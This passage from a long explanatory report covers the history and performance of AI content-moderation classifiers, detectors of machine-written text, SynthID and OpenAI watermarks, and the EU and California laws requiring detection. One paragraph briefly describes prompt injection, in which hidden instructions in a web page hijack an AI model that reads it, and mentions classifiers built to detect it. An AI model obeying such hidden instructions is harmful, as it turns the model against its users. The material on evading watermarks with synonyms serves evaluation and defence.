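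The model had some of the same faults. An early version labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added synthetic sentences that aimed the same insult at a group of people in one and at a random object in another, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Only about 5% of the training data was in languages other than English, and the researchers acknowledged that the label scheme suited American material best.

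At launch, OpenAI offered the service free, but only for checking text from its own API, according to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). In 2024 it rebuilt the classifier on GPT-4o, a much newer generator. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reported a 42% improvement in a test of 40 languages. The new version also accepts images and adds two categories for advice on committing crimes. Its users included Grammarly, a writing assistant, and ElevenLabs, which generates speech.

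OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company switched off the older text-only models in October 2025 after six months' notice. Its *Moderation* guide warns that customers who have built rules around particular scores may need to adjust them whenever the company upgrades the model. Warning customers is better than Jigsaw's silent retraining, but they still can't keep an old version.

### Filters that anyone can download

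Meta instead built Llama Guard by training the generator Llama 2 further on about 14,000 examples to read a conversation and a list of hazards and answer "safe" or "unsafe". It then published the weights. Google did much the same with ShieldGemma, and *TRACE* (2026) lists the later versions that the companies built on newer generators.

| Filter | Built from | Generator released | Filter released |
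|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | July 2023 | December 2023 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | August 2025 | October 2025 |

None of these filters came out before the generator it was built from, although a developer could delay releasing a generator until its filter is ready. The filters can also check text from any source, so the first Llama Guard was available before any generator released in 2024.

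New kinds of attack have also required separate classifiers. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI model that reads it. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier that detects only prompt injection and other attempts to bypass a model's rules.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented a filter that needs less retraining. The user writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it, then gives a verdict. A video game forum could use it to ban posts about cheating without collecting any training examples. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. For its own products, OpenAI often runs a small, fast classifier first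 and applies the reasoning model only to the content it flags.

### How well they work in other languages

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested filters in seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil. Fluent speakers corrected the translations of ordinary harmful and harmless requests. The team also wrote requests for text that encourages or explains things people should not do in a particular country. The scores are the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), multiplied by 100.

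| Model | Ordinary requests, English | Ordinary requests, Southeast Asian languages | Local taboos, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.9 | 90.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 86.0 | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to act as a filter | 94.9 | 92.3 | 65.2 |

OpenAI's service scored nearly 10 points lower after translation, despite its gains in 2024. Scores for local taboos are low even in English, so the filters seem to handle the cultures poorly as well as the languages. The drop may exaggerate the problem, because fewer of those requests counted as harmful and AUPRC tends to fall when harmful items are rarer.

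Llama Guard 4 did worse than the version it replaced. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), whose developers make a competing product, reports the same result for models' replies. On F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100, Llama Guard 3 averaged 65.8 across languages and Llama Guard 4 averaged 53.4. Qwen3Guard 4B, a Chinese filter with a third as many parameters as Llama Guard 4, averaged 78.1. A newer filter is not necessarily better, so people who download one need to test it on their own material.

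Developers also need to set up a released filter properly. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma did best with a threshold of about 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5. Llama Guard 3 also misjudged over 99% of the cases in which a harmless request had led to a harmful reply, often classifying both as safe.

### ROOST and the tools around the filter

A small website that downloads a filter still needs software to act on the scores and staff to review doubtful cases. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million to provide such tools free. One tool, Osprey, donated by the chat platform Discord, applies a platform's rules to events as they happen. Another, Coop, lets moderators review reported content.

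Coop began as a startup's commercial product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025, rebuilt it so that other organizations could run it themselves, and released version 1.0 in June 2026, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Coop connects to free classifiers from Google and OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI added one, free to approved organizations, that looks for previously unseen images of child sexual abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) gives the conditions for using it.

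These tools have better evidence of use than downloadable filters such as Llama Guard, which people can run without reporting it. ROOST reported that the social network Bluesky puts more than 45 million events a day through Osprey, and that its first automated rules led to over 100,000 enforcement actions daily. These figures measure activity rather than accuracy. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) comes closer to showing a benefit. Kyodo, a small messaging platform, pays $260 a month to run Coop and found 19 threats to children in the first two weeks that it would otherwise have missed. ROOST has an interest in reporting successes, but the monthly cost is low enough that even a few real cases would justify it.

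### What lasted

Both label schemes and datasets have stayed in use. All eight categories OpenAI chose in 2022 are among the 13 its service uses in 2026. Jigsaw published about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform for one of its competitions, and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data. In 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on the evaluation set it had released in 2022.

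The classifiers have become outdated much faster than the examples and definitions. Meta released four generations of Llama Guard in under two years, and OpenAI has replaced the model its service launched with. For a developer deciding what to publish early, examples and clear definitions may therefore be more useful than a finished filter. With GPT-2, for example, the sample texts were more useful than the detector OpenAI trained on them.

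But models trained on a dataset also reproduce its makers' mistakes. Detoxify learned Jigsaw's definition of toxicity from its training data, and its developers warn that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

### Whose rules?

That inheritance is part of a wider objection that a few American companies end up deciding what counts as harmful for everyone. Free tools make this more likely, because a small forum will rarely pay to develop its own definitions when a company offers a ready-made set.

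ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that organizations using gpt-oss-safeguard can apply their own policies instead of OpenAI's. The model comes with no default policy. This improves on 13 fixed categories, but a model can't apply a rule well without knowledge of the subject. When Tasawong and colleagues told three general models to consider local norms, the one trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text improved by 7.3 points on taboo requests in the region's languages, while GPT-4o got slightly worse.

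### Filters as tools of censorship

A filter that can apply any policy it is given will also apply a government's ban on criticizing its leaders. Even people acting in good faith can find it hard to draw the line between safety and censorship. Tasawong and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Thai law makes it a crime to insult the family but not to criticize it, though some people consider criticism inappropriate. A company that wanted to avoid trouble could easily tell its filter to block criticism along with insults.

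Older censorship systems relied heavily on lists of forbidden words, which people evade with nicknames and misspellings. A model that applies a written policy could catch many of these evasions, and a censor could ban a new subject within minutes by editing the policy. ROOST says gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which also applies to any copy a censor has.

Withholding the filters would probably not prevent government censorship. Governments were censoring the internet long before these models existed, and a general model can filter about as well. In the Southeast Asian test, GPT-4o, given only instructions, beat every dedicated filter on average at classifying requests. So did Gemma 3, an open model that a government could run on its own computers. Releasing a specialized filter therefore adds little to what a determined censor already has, though it may save some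 effort. The risk is greater where a law makes platforms install a filter and lets officials write its policy in secret.

### Depending on one provider

Perspective's closure shows that a shared service is fragile when one company funds it. Downloadable weights reduce this risk because no company can switch them off, so a platform that preferred Llama Guard 3 to its successor could keep using it.

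The weights still go out of date as slang changes and people invent new ways to evade filters, and someone has to pay for new examples and retraining. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share that cost, so that losing one funder would slow the work but not end it. Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, set a precedent when it moved from Meta to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to hand over Perspective's models and the instructions it gave its labellers before the service closes, which they say would cost very little.

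## OpenAI's AI-text classifier, 2023: a detector released after the generator

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a detector for machine-written text on 31 January 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that schools and colleges had by then spent weeks worrying about cheating. OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

OpenAI trained the detector, a language model, on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a machine. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector labelled 26% of the machine-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly gave 9% of the human-written texts the same label. The announcement also warned that the detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, that people could edit machine-written text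 to get past it, and that nobody should use it as their main evidence.

OpenAI had published these rates on the first day, so they don't explain why it withdrew the detector in July rather than sooner. It had released the detector partly to learn whether an imperfect one was useful, and the feedback may have shown that it wasn't.

### What the published rates meant for a school

Suppose a school runs the detector on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. The detector correctly flags 26 of those 100 and wrongly flags 81 of the other 900. Only about a quarter of its 107 flags are correct, and it misses 74 machine-written essays.

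This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The detector labels 845 of the 1,000 essays correctly, or 84.5%, but a program that labeled every essay human-written would score 90% with no false accusations.

The next table shows what happens if OpenAI improves one of the two rates and leaves the other alone.

| Detector | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
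| As released (26% and 9%) | 26 | 81 | 24% |
| Catches twice as many machine-written essays | 52 | 81 | 39% |
| Catches every machine-written essay | 100 | 81 | 55% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays | 26 | 9 | 74% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written essays | 26 | about 1 | 97% |

With a 9% false positive rate, even a detector that caught every machine-written essay would be wrong in nearly half of its accusations, because honest essays outnumber machine-written ones nine to one. A low false positive rate therefore matters more than a high true positive rate when a flag can lead to punishment. The risk to each student also grows with the number of essays they submit. If errors occur at random, an honest student who submits 20 essays in a year has an 85% chance of at least one false flag.

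The school's real results might have been better, since the name "challenge set" suggests that OpenAI chose difficult texts for it. The Decoder reported that the detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set but only 0.66 on the challenge set. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Flags are also more likely to be right when more people use AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied applications to an American master's program that prohibits AI-written essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the commercial detector GPTZero classified as mainly machine-written. If half of the school's 1,000 essays were machine-written, OpenAI's detector would flag 130 essays correctly and 45 falsely, so about three-quarters of its flags would be right.

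### Essays by non-native writers

Schools kept using other detectors after OpenAI withdrew its own. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) noted that Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to check for plagiarism, had run its detector on 65 million essays in three months. Bloomberg later reported on students falsely accused of cheating, and on Turnitin's statement that its detector wrongly flagged 4% of human-written sentences.

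*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 TOEFL practice essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

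Liang and colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does writing by people with small vocabularies. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, even though a machine had now written part of each essay. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This second result is weaker evidence of bias, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so flagging them was partly correct.

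The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. It also compared young American pupils with people preparing for a language test, who differ in more than their native language. Later work has qualified the finding in several ways:

- Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three kinds of detector. Learners' Czech was less predictable than native pupils' writing, apparently because of grammatical mistakes. But the original English essays still showed the perplexity gap when the researchers measured them with a newer model.
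- Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays, according to its maker's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024).
- Isley and colleagues had no stake in either product. On applications written before ChatGPT, they found no higher rate of false flags for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. People applying to an American graduate school probably write better English than most learners, however.

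Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector wrongly flagged 93% of the manuscripts. Professional human editing lowered the rate for one detector from 17% to 8% and raised it for another from 25% to 32%. The texts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and the study included no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't show that the detectors are biased against non-native writers. It does show that a school's choice of detector can affect the false positive rate more than how its students write.

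Bloomberg reported that OpenAI held back a later detection tool, partly out of concern for students writing in a second language.

### Text detection in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors now very rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human-written passages, from novels to restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research organization, used 495 passages by 99 established writers to test the versions available in June 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, checked 5,000 abstracts of papers published before 2019. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, which included 9,687 English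 texts known to be human-written.

| Share of human-written text wrongly flagged | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range across six genres | 0–0.75% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Isley and colleagues, share of applicants | 0.3% | 0.8% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.02% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

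A detector with a measured error rate of 0% on *n* independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, which is 0.6% for Epoch AI's test and 0.03% for the largest one. Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which makes the results look better, and one of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram. But the tests without these weaknesses support the same conclusion.

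On human-written text, Pangram seems to have reached the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary in 2019. Even so, if nine-tenths of Turnitin's 65 million essays were human-written, a false positive rate of 0.02% would mean 11,700 false accusations in three months.

Detectors also catch nearly all text from someone who simply asks a chatbot for an essay. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 1% of such passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

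Outside such tests, nobody knows which texts are machine-written, and detectors disagree more. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written. GPTZero labelled 108 of them human-written.

People now base serious decisions on these results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 papers from one track in 2026 after Pangram had analysed them. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, October 2026) describes writers who said that editors' detectors had wrongly flagged their work as AI-written.

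General models have also become good detectors. Desai and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon a text and a short set of instructions, with no special training. It detected 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55% of the time. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated strongly with general ability.

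This partly supports the Grover team's view that the best detector is a strong generator, but Pangram, which only classifies text, does equally well. The general models also bring a new danger. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, so releasing a strong classifier of this kind could expose people who need to write anonymously.

### How a new model can defeat a good detector

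Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 to rewrite scientific abstracts. They then trained detectors on different sets of rewrites and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

A detector trained on a model's own output typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught less than 1% of rewrites from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. Detection failed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors', rather than declining steadily over time.

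Pangram had the same weakness. The version on sale in September 2026 missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its makers have since replaced that version.

Retraining helps, but catching more AI-generated text meant wrongly flagging more human writing. When the researchers ran 23 specialized detectors side by side, they caught nearly all the AI-generated text but wrongly flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

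These results strengthen the case for publishing a new model's sample texts early, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so that companies can retrain their detectors in time.

### What an earlier release would have changed

OpenAI could probably have released its 2023 detector before ChatGPT, since it already had suitable human-written text and models that could imitate it. But the detector would still have been poor. Schools had had an early detector, the one for GPT-2, for three years, and The Decoder reported that that detector's AUROC on the challenge set was 0.43, slightly worse than chance.

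With a few months' warning, schools could also have decided what counted as cheating, what a flag could be used for and how a student could appeal. Researchers could have found detectors' problem with non-native writers before teachers relied on the tools, instead of in April 2023. Publishing the test results and giving outside researchers access would have helped more with this than a public website where any teacher could paste in an essay.

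Better training data and methods eventually fixed most of the false positives. But the first strong independent results came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT, and few companies would hold back a finished generator for that long.

More time would not have settled how to classify texts of mixed authorship. A student may write a draft and have a chatbot correct it, or take a chatbot's outline and write every sentence. One collection that Desai and colleagues used counts a text as AI-written prose even when a model changed only about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram ignores light editing. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the text, the best general models judged the prose correctly in only about 80% of cases.

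*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites similar trouble with texts that alternate human and machine sentences. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that peer-review rules allowing some AI help but not too much can't currently be enforced. A school has to decide how much help is acceptable before it can use a detector to enforce the rule.

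Jabarian and Imas found that the detector Pangram remained fairly accurate on passages of under 50 words, while the other detectors they tested became unreliable. Some text, however long, gives no evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

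## SynthID, and the laws that require a detector with each generator

Pangram and the text classifier that OpenAI withdrew look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. A watermark is a trace that the developer adds on purpose, either during generation or just before the user receives the content, so someone has to design the marking and the detector together.

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. Google introduced it for images in August 2023 and has since extended it to video, audio and text. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use it. The detector checks only whether an item has a SynthID watermark, so it can't recognize output from generators that don't add one.

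### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID for images uses two neural networks that Google DeepMind trained together. One changes a picture's pixels in ways too small for people to see, and the other looks for those changes. The mark has to survive cropping, compression and recolouring.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) gives results from Google DeepMind's own tests of SynthID-O, a version for partner companies. After the most damaging alterations tested, the detector still found 99.72% of the marks, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37%. Google has not published these rates for its public detector, but acknowledges that it can, very rarely, find a mark that isn't there.

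The image watermark does not depend on how a particular generator works, so other companies could adopt it. For the same reason, a detector available today can identify images from a generator released next year, if the developer adds the same mark. Detectors that rely on accidental traces may fail on new generators, as Pangram did on Muse-Glimmer. The first marked generator had to come out before there was anything to detect, but once a watermark is established, its detector can be ready before each new generator that uses it.

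### How SynthID marks a text

A text has no pixels to alter, so the mark has to go into the choice of words. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in October 2024, changes how the system draws each token (a word or part of a word):

1. The system combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to assign a 0 or a 1 to every token that could come next. The digits look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
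2. It draws a number of candidates according to the model's probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
3. It pairs the candidates off. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and the system settles ties at random.
4. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a new set of digits, until one token is left. The system adds that token to the text and starts again.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the language model. It recalculates the digits for the tokens in the text and averages them. The average is close to 0.5 in ordinary writing and higher in marked writing.

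A simplified case with two candidates and one round shows why this works. Suppose the model gives "warm" and "cold" equal probability. If "warm" has a 1 and "cold" a 0, "cold" can win only when both candidates are "cold", so "warm" appears 75% of the time. If the digits are reversed, "warm" appears 25% of the time, and if both words have the same digit, 50%. Averaged over all the possible digits, each word still appears half the time, but the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% without the marking.

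More generally, the expected average after one round is 0.5 + (1 − Σ*p*²)/4, where the *p*s are the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the average is only 0.545. If only one token is possible, the average is exactly 0.5 and the text carries no mark. A watermark therefore can't help detect a generated list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, and it works poorly on mathematics.

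Short texts are harder to check for a watermark because chance affects their averages more. The average of *n* random digits typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√*n*. If every word were a choice between two equally likely options, an average of 0.625 would occur in about 4% of unmarked texts of 50 words, and in about 1 in 5,000 of those of 200 words.

Google DeepMind tested whether marking text affected its quality by comparing user ratings of nearly 20 million real Gemini responses, some marked and some not. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that marking did not make answers noticeably less satisfying, but users can't rate errors they don't notice. The experiment did not measure how well the marks survive when people edit the text.

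Google has since published its code for marking text, according to InfoQ (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it would mark text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID, and Information Age reported that the company expected to do so worldwide.

### Who could use the detectors, and when

| Generator | Generator's release | Detector | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Imagen (images) | 2023, with marks from August | SynthID | Selected testers from May 2025, everyone from 7 October 2026 |
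| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (images) | October 2023 | Trained classifier | Approved testers from May 2024 |
| OpenAI's Sora (video) | December 2024 | Classifier promised in February 2024 | No public release |
| ChatGPT's image generator | March 2025 | Verify | Everyone from May 2026 |
| Meta's Voicebox (speech) | Withheld | Classifier described in June 2023 | No public release |
| ChatGPT (text) | November 2022 | textGrain | Approved applicants from October 2026 |

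In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced that anyone could use Google's detector website. Google had by then been marking pictures for more than three years, and people had been able to check its own pictures and videos in the Gemini app since late 2025. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the website also reads marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon read Apple's. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and can check images, video and audio but not text.

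People use the detector heavily, but they check only a small share of the marked content. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026) gives a total of over 180 billion by October. The total therefore grew by more than 500 million a day, while people make about 1 million checks a day. Some of those checks will be of unmarked files, so people check fewer than 1 in 500 of the newly marked items.

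Social networks could close that gap by checking every upload automatically, but the website's terms ban automated checks. OpenAI writes in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that "labels only help where people encounter content", and its detector is more useful to social networks because developers can connect it to their own systems.

OpenAI had previously tried a classifier without a watermark. In May 2024 it gave approved testers a tool for recognizing DALL·E 3's pictures, and reported that the tool caught about 98% of them while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.5% of pictures not made by AI. But it flagged only 5% to 10% of pictures from other companies' generators. Unlike a watermark, the classifier could recognize pictures made before it existed.

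Sora was OpenAI's best opportunity to release a detector first. The company announced the video generator in February 2024, almost ten months before releasing it, and promised a classifier for Sora's videos. It could at least have published many sample videos, as it had published GPT-2's texts. Instead it launched Sora with visible watermarks, signed metadata and a search tool for its own staff. OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs, but not video, as content its public Verify tool supports.

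Verify looks for two signals, SynthID and C2PA metadata. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. C2PA metadata is a record attached to a file that identifies the tool that made or edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard. The tool's maker signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. People can't use the public key to forge a record, so publishing the checking software is much safer than publishing a watermark's secret key.

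However, uploads, screenshots and changes of file format can remove metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A watermark carries less information but is more likely to survive, so OpenAI uses both. If Verify finds neither signal, it reports no conclusion about where the picture came from.

Meta came closest to describing a detector before releasing a generator. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse, but published a description of a classifier that could tell Voicebox's speech from real speech. This protected few people, because outsiders had neither the classifier nor the model they would have needed to make training examples for their own classifier, and criminals could already use other companies'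 voice generators.

### Knott and colleagues' proposal

Each of these companies decided for itself whether outsiders could check its output. Knott and colleagues wanted a law that would instead make a reliable public detector a condition of releasing a generator.

They compared this with food labelling. People have no universal right to know what is in their food, but in some settings their need is strong enough to justify a rule. Similarly, a teacher needs to know whether a student understands the material, and a moderator needs to know whether a post belongs to a mass-produced campaign.

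The proposal assumed that reliable detection would need the developer's help, which has proved only partly true for text. The best commercial detectors now catch nearly all unedited chatbot writing without that help, but they have failed suddenly on new models, which supports the view that a detector is more dependable when the developer takes part.

Knott and colleagues wanted the law to require a result rather than a technique, so that it would not become outdated. For example, a company could keep a private log of the text it generates for users instead of watermarking it. A log seems better at detecting text that has been paraphrased, but the stored text may include medical or personal matters.

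They also made several suggestions about the detector itself:

- It should give a probability with a margin of uncertainty, and point out which passages of a long text a machine probably wrote.
- It could decline to judge very short texts.
- Developers should test it on human and machine-made examples that it did not see in training, and against the evasion methods in use at the time.
- Someone should combine the separate detectors into one tool, so that people need not try each company's in turn.

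The authors thought companies had their own reason to cooperate. A generator trained repeatedly on machine-made content can deteriorate, so developers need to be able to remove such content from their training data.

Knott and colleagues expected open models to be the hardest to regulate. Most are modifications of a few well-known models, so a rule for the original developers would cover many of them, and licences could require later developers to keep the marking. But state-sponsored propagandists and other determined groups would ignore the rule. The researchers accepted this and did not expect detection to be perfect.

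### What Europe and California require

Lawmakers adopted parts of this idea. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

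The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. According to the code, signing is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. By 18 November, 103 organizations had signed the section for developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI were not on the list, but the Act still applies to them if they offer generators in the EU.

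California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is closer to Knott and colleagues' proposal in that the law itself requires a free public detector, but it does not cover text. CEPA notes that the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content.

| | EU: Article 50(2) and the code | California: AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those offering generators in the EU | Those with more than 1 million monthly users |
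| Content covered | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Hidden marking | Usually signed metadata and a watermark, but one method is enough for text | Must convey the developer, the system, the time and an identifier |
| Detector | Free in principle, under the code | Free, public and usable by other software |
| Main exemptions | Standard editing, and texts under 200 tokens under the code | Services offering only films, television, games and similar content not made by users |
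| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | $5,000 per violation per day |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, gave systems already on the European market four extra months to comply. California's law was due to take effect in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment postponed it.

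Neither law requires a developer to release its detector before its generator, or to prove to a regulator that the detector works before releasing the generator. Knott and colleagues proposed requiring such proof.

The laws seem to have influenced when companies acted. OpenAI added audio support to Verify and opened it to other companies' software on 31 July 2026, two days before the duties began in both places. Mistral published its own text watermark on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period ended. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

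Signatories of the European code must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can, for example, run a shared detector or add a public "signpost" that identifies which company's detector to use. Fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's system separately, according to IPTC, a standards organization for news media. The code does not require detectors that work without a mark. Slaughter and May reports that the code's drafters considered the technology too immature.

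### OpenAI's watermark for European text

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI said it would add a watermark called textGrain to eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Companies that use its models through the API can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

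OpenAI could have done this sooner. Willison (2024), quoting a Wall Street Journal article on the company's internal documents, notes that OpenAI already had working prototypes for a couple of years. A survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But the newspaper also reported that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks and a rival did not. A law that binds every company removes much of that disadvantage. So far, OpenAI has made marking the default only where the law requires it.

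Like SynthID, textGrain affects which words the model chooses. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) quotes a simplified example from Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical paper. If a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold", half the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Some earlier methods left no randomness once the key and the preceding words were fixed, so a user who asked the same question twice could get the same answer. OpenAI limits how much randomness the mark may use up. A stronger mark is easier to detect but leaves less variety.

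OpenAI tuned the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. In a separate test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when it replaced a quarter.

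A European school that checked 1,000 essays of this length, 100 of them written by ChatGPT, would get results like these:

| What students did to ChatGPT's text | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 9 | 91% |
| Replaced 10% of the words | 66 | 9 | 88% |
| Replaced 25% of the words | 17 | 9 | 65% |

This is much better than OpenAI's 2023 classifier, which would have been right in only 24% of its accusations. Non-native writers should also be no more likely than anyone else to be falsely accused, because a random key has nothing to do with how well someone writes English.

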